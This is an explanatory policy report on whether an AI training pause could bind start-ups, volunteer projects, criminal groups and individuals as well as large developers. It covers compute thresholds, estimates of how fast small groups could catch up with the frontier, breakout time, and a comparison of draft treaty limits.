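# Applying an AI training pause to small and non-state actors as well as large developers

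## What a training pause restricts, and whom it might miss

A training pause is a rule that forbids anyone to train artificial intelligence (AI) above a stated limit. Supporters fear that developers will soon build systems nobody can control, and they want to give safety research time to catch up. A *pause regime* is a binding pause together with the means of checking and enforcing it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of this kind. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff think that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe.

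Debate about a pause mostly concerns a few *large developers*, the companies that train the most capable models in data centers they own or contract. A pause would also have to bind *small actors*, meaning here any private person or group other than a large developer, lawful or not. Otherwise it would last only until one of them caught up with the large developers. No binding pause appears to have been in force anywhere by early December 2026, so most of the evidence comes from proposals, technical estimates and the record of comparable controls.

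### Training a model and running it

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The developer starts with random values, feeds the model text and has it predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). An automatic procedure measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of tokens, the predictions are good enough to be useful. Developers call this long first stage pretraining. In a shorter stage that follows, called post-training, they train the model to follow instructions or work through hard problems.

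Running a model, for example to reply to a user's message, is called inference. It does not change the model's parameters.

Training a model takes far more computation than running it to produce a reply. Computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, and running takes about two. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A reply of 1,000 tokens from that model takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 10³, or 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The training run uses as much computation as thirty billion replies, and the developer must finish it before the model can give even one good reply.

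### Why chips are the usual point of control

Nvidia's H100, a chip commonly used as a yardstick, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its rated peak for this kind of arithmetic, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. A single H100 would need about 475 years for the run in the example, while 3,000 of them would need about two months. The chips must combine their corrections to the parameters before the next step can start, so developers put them in one place and join them with very fast links. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty gives a price of roughly $500,000 for sixteen H100s in 2025, so buying 3,000 would cost about $90 million (renting them for two months costs much less). The run in the example is modest, since by 2025, according to MIRI, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the first being OpenAI's GPT-4.

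Chips are much easier to control than the other ingredients of a model. Anyone can copy code and data at almost no cost, and researchers take methods with them when they change employers. But chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and very few firms produce them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates them, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines TSMC needs for them. Scher and colleagues base their case for verification on AI chips, which are expensive, specialized and needed by the thousands for frontier development.

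Computing power is a loose measure of capability, though. 80,000 Hours (2026) compares limiting it to limiting a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. Scher and colleagues take the computation needed for a given capability to have historically fallen by a factor of three each year, so they would restrict some research as well as training.

An inspector also can't tell what chips are doing by counting them. Companies run models for millions of users on the same sort of hardware they use for training, and an opinion column in The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, points out that a data center training a new model looks from outside exactly like one answering questions about recipes. A regime that forbids training but permits running models therefore needs inspectors or monitoring devices inside the building. Scher and colleagues would begin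 with inspectors who have continuous physical access, and later shift some of the work to tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, which engineers have yet to develop.

### What a pause regime would forbid and what it would leave alone

The MIRI draft bans training runs above a *strict threshold* of 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs above a *monitored threshold* of 10²² FLOP, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. The run in the example above would therefore be illegal. The draft sets a separate, lower limit for post-training. Anyone who owns chips with more combined capacity than sixteen H100s would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The draft also restricts research that would make these limits useless, such as methods for training with far less computation or across many distant machines.

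Most of what people now do with AI would remain legal. 80,000 Hours points out that if governments stopped companies from building anything more powerful tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they do today. Businesses could keep finding uses for existing models, and scientists could keep studying them. The MIRI draft also allows narrow systems, such as those for self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and industrial automation, and sets its limits so as to exclude most household and personal computing.

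The exemption for running existing models depends on the assumption that nobody can cause a catastrophe merely by running one. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that once a developer has trained a model that is catastrophic in use, or one that can do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control running as well as training, and that those controls would intrude on far more people. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had begun to help build its own successors across the industry. If he is right, a pause that starts late may also have to restrict running models, and small actors would be most affected because they mostly run models and seldom train large ones.

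### The position in late 2026

By the end of 2026, slowing AI development had prominent supporters but no legal force. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (Shapira, 2026). The letter, as quoted in Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, asks Washington to support international work on the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. Amodei's September essay called for outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with China, but said that pacing did not mean halting training. Late that month, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and audits, but nothing in it legally compels them to change their behavior, according to Homeland Security Newswire's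 *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. At about the same time, the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents and to talk further. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can check either the original date or the new one. In the essay that announced the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called an actual pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Most recently, at a White House meeting on December 3, the accord's signatories promised minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) from the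 Russian state outlet Sputnik, which quotes the White House statement. All of these corporate promises come from large companies, and no start-up or volunteer project has made one or been asked to.

### Five kinds of small actor

Small actors differ in their money, skill, intentions, and visibility to regulators. The entries below are rough judgments, and many real groups would fit partly in two rows.

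| Kind | Money | Skill | Intent | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-ups | From very little to hundreds of millions of dollars | High | Lawful and commercial | High: registered, with investors and staff |
| Academic groups | Grants and shared university machines | High | Lawful; they usually publish their methods | High |
| Volunteer open-model projects | Little of their own; donated computing time | Uneven, sometimes excellent | Lawful; many publish models on principle | Public work, sometimes by anonymous members in many countries |
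| Criminal or ideological groups | Anything from nothing to a great deal | Usually low, but they can recruit | Hostile, or indifferent to the law | Low, on purpose |
| Individuals | Savings, a few consumer chips, a rental account | Mostly low, with rare experts | Nearly always harmless | Low, because there are so many of them |

A regulator can treat start-ups and academic groups much like large companies, because they too have an address, a bank account and somebody in charge. They also have something to lose, such as a license, a grant or the next round of investment. If the rule is clear, most will comply without anyone having to look for them.

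A pause is harder to enforce against volunteer projects. EleutherAI, which began in 2020 as a group of hobbyists on a chat server, trained several widely used open models on computing time donated by companies. Such a project is easy to find because it works in public, but it may have no legal entity to fine, and its members may live in a dozen different countries. The practical way to restrict such a group is probably through the companies that lend it chips and the sites that host its files.

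A regime must find criminal and ideological groups before it can do anything about them. A *covert actor* is any such group, start-up or lone expert that sets out to break the limit and hide it. A license requirement does not stop covert actors, because they can ignore the requirement or forge a license.

Individuals are difficult to cover because there are so many of them. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so sixteen H100s equal roughly 50 to 160 home machines. Hardly anyone owns that much, so a regime can ignore nearly all individuals without losing anything. The exceptions are a few experts who might rent or steal access to far more computing power. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. That helps an investigator somewhat, although repeating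 a published method takes less talent than inventing one.

A regulator can't determine an applicant's intent from a registration form. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, included trained scientists and bought chemicals through companies it had set up for the purpose. On paper, those companies were ordinary businesses. A regime that sorts applicants by legal form would class a group like that with lawful small actors, so the checks on that category need to help find unlawful ones.

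### Two meanings of a level playing field

A pause has a *level playing field* when the limit reaches everyone able to exceed it, so that nobody gains by being small or hidden. This could mean either applying the same limits, reporting requirements and penalties to everyone, or making compliance about as burdensome for a small lab as for a giant company.

The registration threshold in the MIRI draft shows how evening out the burden can conflict with preventing evasion. The threshold is 16 H100s, about the size of a well-funded university lab's cluster. Suppose one lab has 20 H100s and a large developer has 100,000. Both must keep their chips in monitored facilities. The developer can admit inspectors to data centers it already guards, at a cost that is small relative to its budget. The lab may have to ship its machines to another site and book time on them, which would delay its doctoral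 students' work. Exempting universities would even out the burden, but it would also give a covert actor a good reason to look for a university willing to cooperate.

### The objection that a pause binds only the careful

Free Beacon states the main objection in terms of national defense: "Unilateral disarmament does not work, especially for a country already under attack." The argument draws on nuclear weapons and hacking. Five recognized states had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was created, and four more have acquired them since, so on this view a treaty restrains only the countries that were willing to be restrained. Attackers have also used an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify) against Taiwanese government websites, and a training pause cannot recall a model that has already been released.

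People who favor a pause accept much of this. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a joint American and Chinese halt without enforcement elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up. They conclude that the limit has to be global. Scott Alexander, an essayist who argued in the autumn of 2026 against pressing companies to stop on their own, still supports a global pause, according to *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026). So the disagreement is about whether any set of rules can reach the people who would not have stopped voluntarily.

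Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests a partial solution in which a company pauses training and resumes if the others don't follow. This could work among a handful of large developers that watch one another closely. It is much less useful against small actors, because nobody can check whether a group has stopped training if they don't know it exists.

The nuclear comparison is also weaker for small actors. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and no private group is known to have built one. This is largely because the material is so hard to get, which is an argument for controlling an input. But no one ever sold enriched uranium the way Nvidia sells chips, in huge numbers to ordinary commercial customers. Whether the objection succeeds against a pause meant to cover everyone depends on how much a small group could do with the chips and models it could get, and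 on how well governments could find and stop it. The later sections examine both questions, starting with how long such a group would need to catch up.

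## Estimating how soon a small group could match today's frontier

A small group can match a frontier model once the computation needed for that level of capability has fallen to what the group can supply. Suppose the frontier developer used F FLOP and the group can muster C FLOP in a year, and call the ratio between them R. *Algorithmic progress*, meaning better methods and data, divides the requirement by some factor g each year, so after t years it is F/gᵗ. The group catches up when that equals C, which happens at

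t = ln(R) / ln(g)

The estimate depends on the logarithm of R, so an error in R changes it much less than a similar error in g. Halving R from 2,500 to 1,250 shortens the wait by 9%, while doubling g from 3 to 6 shortens it by 39%.

A group with 16 H100s, the most that the MIRI draft would let anyone keep unmonitored, could do about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year by running them at 40% of their peak speed. The largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. That makes R about 2,500, so the group would need about 2,500 years if methods never improved. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on g.

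### How fast the requirement falls

The main published estimates of g run from about 3 to about 60. The lowest comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023. The paper starts from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters N and the number of tokens D in its training data. The predicted error is a fixed floor plus two terms, A/Nᵅ and B/Dᵝ, which shrink as N and D grow. The paper assumes that better methods make a later model behave as if its N and D were larger, by factors that grow exponentially with time. Fitting those factors to the historical record implies that the pretraining computation needed for a given error fell by about 3× a year.

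The fit assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a later Epoch AI newsletter essay giving one co-author's own views, calls this assumption clearly false. It cites a critic, Parker Whitfill, who argues that the true rate could be much faster or as much as nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability by test scores instead. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale and assumed that a model's capability equals k·ln(F) + b, where F is the computation used to train it, k is how much extra computation helps, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta used one recipe at several sizes within each family, so differences in capability should come from computation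 alone. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

Ho and his co-authors give a range of 1 to 50, mainly because the three model families give different values of k. If extra computation helps only a little, better methods must explain more of the improvement, and the Llama 3.1 family alone implies about 20× a year. They are suspicious of that family's result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

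MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate and uses the simplest of the three methods. For each of twelve capability levels, the author found the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training computation than any earlier model, and drew a trend line through them. The median saving in computation was 16× a year, and an average weighted by his confidence in each level was about 60×. Estimates for individual levels ranged from 2× to about 30,000×, so any one of them is unreliable.

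These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The MIRI estimate counts the benefits of post-training, which the 2024 estimate leaves out. It also includes distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, while Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models. Distillation can greatly reduce training computation. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the stronger model's capabilities with 3% of its training computation.

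MIRI's author calls what he measures catch-up progress, to distinguish it from progress at the frontier. A small group trying to match an existing model can copy from a stronger model and knows in advance what will work, while a frontier developer has neither advantage. Catch-up progress is therefore the right quantity to use, even though his estimate is the least certain. Critics who commented on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* pointed out that developers increasingly train for the benchmarks, and that reasoning models, which work at length on a problem before answering, shift some of the computation from training to running the model. One also attributed the result to two models that had used an unusual amount of computation for their capability. When the author reran the analysis without them, the average was 44× and the median was still 16×.

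As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with an order of magnitude less training computation. That is equivalent to a reduction of about 40× a year, although it is only one pair. He also predicted that by late September 2026 somebody would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a capable open model from a year earlier, using about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, which is almost exactly what sixteen H100s can do in a year. That prediction is now due and can be checked.

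Overall estimates of catch-up progress are closer together than the headline numbers. MIRI gives 20× a year (80% interval 2× to 200×), and an essay for Epoch AI gives 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×). Others are lower, such as Amodei's guess of about 4× in 2025, quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. A value between 10× and 20× a year seems the most sensible for planning before a pause, with 3× as an optimistic case.

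### The estimates in years

The table applies the formula to two groups, one with 16 H100s and one with 1,000. The 1,000 chips would cost about $30 million at MIRI's 2025 price and would bring R down to about 40. Both results are calculated, and no one has observed a small group match the frontier this way.

| Yearly factor g | Basis | Years with 16 H100s | Years with 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
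| 3 | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| 10 | Epoch AI, author's best guess | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 1.9 | 0.9 |

R is uncertain too. The headlines in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* up to December 3, 2026 include no estimate of the largest run newer than the one for Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the largest runs at probably more than 10²⁶ FLOP and their growth at about 5× a year. If that growth continued, the largest run at the end of 2026 would be around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The machines for a bigger run exist. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site could do about 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in the 90 to 100 days that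 GPT-4 took. Since GPT-4 used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, that site could have put over 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP into a single run of the same length. A tenfold larger R would add 2.1 years to the wait at g = 3 and about seven months at g = 60.

But Grok 4 was an inefficient model. OpenAI released GPT-5 a month later with similar performance and, according to figures in the Epoch AI essay, about a fifth of the training computation. A group that only wanted to match that performance could aim for 10²⁶ FLOP, which shortens the wait by 1.5 years at g = 3 and by about five months at g = 60. The two corrections roughly cancel, so 2,500 is still a reasonable figure.

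The formula also omits the time the training run takes, since it gives only the date when a year of the group's computing would be enough. Suppose the group starts at time s and trains for τ years with the methods known at the start. Then s = ln(R/τ)/ln(g), and the finishing date s + τ is earliest when τ = 1/ln(g), which is eleven months at g = 3 and three months at g = 60. With these run lengths, the sixteen-H100 group finishes after 8.1 years at g = 3 and 2.5 years at g = 60, instead of the 7.1 and 1.9 years given by the formula. A longer run would finish later than waiting for improved methods and training for less time. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* puts the economic limit on run length for frontier developers at about nine months.

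Experiments also use computing time. Most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. A group following a published recipe needs fewer experiments but would probably still need some.

### What a pause would do to the rate of progress

All these values of g come from years when companies spent heavily on larger models and many researchers published what they learned. A pause would stop the largest experiments, and the MIRI draft would also restrict research on training efficiency. Both changes should lower g, but how much is hard to know.

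Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give the best reason to expect a large drop in the pace of progress. They trained small models with old and new methods and compared the computation needed to reach the same error. Around 2017, researchers began replacing the LSTM, an older language model design, with the transformer, which nearly all large language models now use. This reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 8 at one level of error and 29 at a lower one. Extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023, the reduction was a factor of several hundred. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of the total gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The many smaller improvements they tested reduced computation by a combined factor of less than 10. Much of what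 looked like a steady flow of new ideas may therefore have been a few ideas that save more as computing budgets grow, in which case a cap on computing would slow progress substantially.

Gundlach and his co-authors also conclude that small developers have gained far less from new methods than large ones. This holds for very small budgets, where they find less than a 100-fold gain over about a decade, compared with 22,000-fold in the 2024 estimate. The finding is less reassuring about the group in the example, because sixteen H100s do about fifteen times as much computation in a year as the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP they use as the budget for 2023. The result also depends on extrapolating from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP across several orders of magnitude, which the Epoch AI essay calls heroic.

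*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives a reason to expect a smaller drop. It lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much computing researchers used to develop each. A cap of eight H100s would still have allowed half of them. This count doesn't measure how much of the total gain came from that half, but a cap on chips alone would leave researchers plenty to do. The Epoch essay also attributes much of recent progress to better training data, and improving data doesn't obviously require a large cluster.

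For these reasons, a pause that lasts more than a few months probably needs limits on research, as Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window*. He adds that limits on human researchers would be much less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves. According to Amodei, AI systems had begun to do so by September 2026.

A slowdown in g could matter more than any limit on chips. Suppose that ln(g), the yearly progress on a logarithmic scale, halves every two years after the pause starts (an invented figure, for illustration). Total progress is then limited. If g starts at 6, the requirement never falls by more than a factor of about 180, so the group with sixteen H100s never catches up, and the group with 1,000 takes 3.6 years instead of 2.1. If g starts at 60, the sixteen-H100 group still catches up, in 3.1 years instead of 1.9.

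### Cheaper hardware, a head start and the claim of a decade

A group with a fixed budget can buy more computing each year as chips improve. The amount a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021, according to *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, a page by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause. That is a factor of 1.32 a year. Adding ln(1.32) to ln(g) shortens the wait for the first group from 7.1 years to 5.7 at g = 3 and from 4.4 to 3.8 at g = 6, but makes little difference at g = 60. The effect disappears if the group can't buy new chips, or if it obeys a limit stated in *H100-equivalents*, which counts a chip twice as fast as an H100 as two.

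Starting from an already released model helps far more. If the remaining training takes 1% of the computation of the frontier run, R for the sixteen-H100 group falls from 2,500 to 25. The wait is then 2.9 years at g = 3, 1.8 years at g = 6, and about nine months at g = 60. The g = 60 figure counts some of the advantage twice, because MIRI's catch-up rate already includes models that learned from stronger ones. The 1% is an assumption, but a released model does provide a head start, since the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months rather than years.

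PauseAI is much more optimistic. It expects that non-state actors could not secretly gather the resources to train an artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as people at most intellectual work, for at least a decade after large companies could. For sixteen H100s to need at least ten years to match a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, g would have to be no more than 2.2, or 1.7 if the group can also buy cheaper hardware. For 1,000 H100s, g would have to be about 1.4 or less. The long-run rate that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct, 2.1× a year, is just below the 2.2 limit, but the other estimates exceed it.

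However, PauseAI's claim is about a more capable system than Grok 4, and such a system may take more computation. If it took 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the sixteen-H100 group would need about 11 years at g = 3, 7 at g = 6 and 3 at g = 60. PauseAI also wants to pause the relevant work on hardware and algorithms, which would slow progress in both. So a very strict pause might make the claim true, but someone deciding how strict to make the pause shouldn't assume that the claim is true.

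### Breakout time

Designers of an AI pause have borrowed the term *breakout time* from nuclear diplomacy to describe how long it would take to reach a dangerous capability, which is not the same as matching today's frontier. A country's nuclear breakout time is how long it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it abandoned its commitments. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's centrifuges and stock of enriched uranium so that this would take at least a year, long enough for other governments to notice and respond.

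A proposal from September 2026 would set the limit of an AI pause in the same way. Governments would ask how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the permitted level to a dangerous one, rather than choose an amount of computation that seems safe. The proposal calls for this breakout time to be at least two to three years. An AI would count as dangerous if it could improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons. If a leaked method or a newly released model shortened the breakout time, governments would lower the permitted level of capability or the number of chips that anyone may hold. The proposal also suggests destroying the parameters of the most capable existing models, because a violator who starts further back would need longer.

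For a breakout time of T years, the dangerous training run must be at least gᵀ times larger than the largest run a violator could complete in a year. For a three-year breakout time, that ratio is 27 at g = 3, 216 at g = 6 and 216,000 at g = 60. If a violator had sixteen H100s and the dangerous run required 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the breakout time would reach three years only if g were below about 14.

Nobody can yet measure breakout time for AI the way inspectors can estimate it for a nuclear program, by counting centrifuges and knowing how much uranium a bomb needs. The amount of computation a dangerous model would take is unknown, and published estimates of g differ by a factor of twenty. A more capable model may also speed up the research that leads to the next one, whereas enriched uranium doesn't help a country enrich more of it faster. Barnett thinks it may be impossible to recognize the point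 after which governments can no longer restrain AI, and recommends acting early for that reason. The September proposal allows for the uncertainty by setting a long target. If the estimate is three times too long, a target of three years still leaves one year, while a target of one year leaves four months.

Tighter chip limits can restore only part of the lost breakout time. Halving the number of chips a violator can use adds ln(2)/ln(g) years, which is about eight months at g = 3 and two months at g = 60. If progress is near the higher rate, governments would have to halve the limit every two months to keep the breakout time from shrinking, and the limit would soon be low enough to cover home computers.

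## Writing limits that do not depend on the developer's size

Once governments know roughly how much computation worries them, they have to decide what to base the limit on. They can use the company's revenue or size, the training run's total FLOP, or the number or speed of the chips in one place. Each choice exempts different actors, and a limit based on company size exempts nearly all the small actors that a pause would need to stop.

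### Limits on the company

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Illinois SB 315 also has a $500 million revenue threshold.

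Exempting small developers makes sense for a disclosure law. A company with thirty employees would struggle with the paperwork, and if five of the six leading developers publish their plans, the public learns most of what it wanted to know. But if a pause binds only five of the six, the last one can keep training and will find it easier to get chips and staff.

Revenue is also a poor guide to what a developer can train. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, estimated that a 10²⁶ FLOP run costs about $104 million, including an allowance for bugs and failed attempts. Investors will pay that much before a company has sold anything. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without a product on sale, so a revenue test would have classed it as a small business. Such a test would also miss volunteer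 projects that run on donated chips, which have no revenue, and criminal groups, which don't file accounts.

A pause that exempted firms below $500 million would also give researchers and investors who wanted to continue training a strong reason to move to those firms. Counting affiliates toward the limit stops a large developer from using its own subsidiary to continue, but the developer could still take a minority stake in an independent start-up.

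### Limits on the training run

A limit on total FLOP applies equally to a student and to Google, but it is hard to define what counts toward the total. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computation that optimizes a model's parameters, including fine-tuning, learning by trial and error, and large searches over training settings if they update parameters.

Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, counts computation more broadly in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025). The count includes every calculation that could have affected the finished model, back to the point where a person significantly changed the input. A distilled model's total therefore includes the training computation of the larger model it learned from, and a fine-tuned model's total includes that of the original. The count excludes the computation used for trial models that a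 person looked at and discarded.

The two definitions can give very different totals. Suppose a start-up uses 10²² FLOP to distill Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The total is 10²² under the MIRI definition and about 3.8 × 10²⁵ under Aguirre's. Aguirre's count closes a loophole, since distillation is one of the cheapest ways for a small group to catch up, but it also assigns the full total to a hobbyist who adjusts the same Llama model over a weekend. With this count, his example of a registration rule, which starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, would cover many people who own a single chip if it were not limited to companies operating in the United States. Read literally, that limit also leaves out universities and volunteer projects.

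By itself, a limit on training runs relies on people to disclose them. To check the total computation used, an inspector has to know which chips someone has and how long those chips have been running, so the limit on runs needs to be paired with a limit on hardware.

### Limits on the hardware

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, included a hardware test. It required reports on any single data center with a peak speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s and networking of 100 gigabits per second, according to the law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s, so no small actor came near it. Fenwick also points out that developers are learning to train one model across several sites, which would avoid a test applied to each data center separately.

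The MIRI draft sets a much lower limit. A *covered cluster* is any set of AI chips with more combined capacity than 16 H100s, and its owner must keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between the machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if somebody has networked them to work together. An owner therefore can't avoid the rule by unplugging the cables between machines in one room, or by moving half the machines across the street and connecting the buildings with a fast cable. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits because ordinary internet connections outside data centers are slower than that. Their current draft also caps the chips' combined memory.

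H100s usually come in servers of eight. Two such servers are exactly at the limit, and a third in the same building makes a covered cluster. The definition does not mention ownership, so three professors with one server each in the same building could together have a covered cluster. The limit counts capacity, so newer chips reach it in smaller numbers. Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H100, is about 2.3 times as fast at the same arithmetic, so a single server of eight B200s exceeds the limit.

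The limit of 16 is a compromise. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think anything below 100 may be quite difficult. A lower limit would be even harder to enforce and would affect more hobbyists, but they say the limit might have to fall to eight. An earlier version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to its notes, 16 is twice what the book calls clearly safe.

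A limit on how much hardware a group can own does not cover groups that rent time on a registered cluster, so the regime has to regulate them through the company that rents out the chips. The limit also does not stop anyone from training for a long time on a small cluster.

### Four proposals compared

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which set numerical limits. These four are the MIRI draft, Aguirre's essay, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), and the "pause button" plan in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). The table also gives speeds in H100s, counting each as 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

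| Proposal | Forbids runs above | Oversees runs above | Oversees hardware above | Caps speed at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP (approval and monitoring) | 16 H100s | No cap |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (license) | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (100 H100s) | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) |
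| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (registration) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (100,000 H100s), for running a model |

The figure for Al Ramiah and colleagues is the least certain. Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, lists 10²⁵ FLOP as the limit, but the pause-button paper's discussion of thresholds gives that number only as an example of what regulatory proposals cite.

The strict limits differ by a factor of a thousand partly because they serve different purposes. Aguirre wants his cap to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He accepts that it might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems, which he would handle through regulation and strict legal liability. In addition to their limit, Miotti and colleagues would ban some kinds of system outright, such as AI that improves other AI. Scher and colleagues want to stop well before anything dangerous exists, and they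 have no further rules for managing dangerous systems that do get built.

Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model takes, and the proposals leave different margins for error. In 2025 a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP was about twice the largest known run, so it would have allowed every training run up to then but stopped developers soon afterwards. The MIRI limit of 10²⁴ FLOP was below what many developers had already used. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit. They deliberately set it below the frontier to leave room for methods to improve. The thousandfold difference between the two limits is equivalent to about six years of progress at g = 3 or three years at g = 10. At the faster rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028 would produce a model about as good as a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2025.

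Training costs indicate which developers each limit would affect. Clark estimated that a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost $10.4 million in early 2024. At the same price per FLOP, 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $1 billion, 10²⁴ about $1 million and 10²² about $10,000. No small actor is likely to reach a limit of 10²⁷. A limit of 10²⁵ would affect well-funded start-ups and perhaps a national university consortium. A limit of 10²⁴ would stop runs that a new start-up could fund from its first investment round, and a doctoral student with a modest computing grant could exceed a limit of 10²².

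So only the MIRI draft would affect many small actors from the start. Under the limits of Miotti and colleagues or Aguirre, the group with 16 H100s from the catch-up estimates could legally train all year without telling anybody. That is acceptable if a model trained with 2 × 10²³ FLOP is harmless, as it probably was with the methods of 2025. Aguirre's higher limits spare small developers considerable trouble, but somebody would have to lower them before new methods make such a model harmful.

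### Checking the run limit against the hardware limit

A compute limit on training runs protects against covert actors only if the largest cluster they can keep off the register would take too long to reach it. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of peak speed do about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (16 × 0.4 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴). At that rate, they pass 10²² FLOP in about 18 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in about five years.

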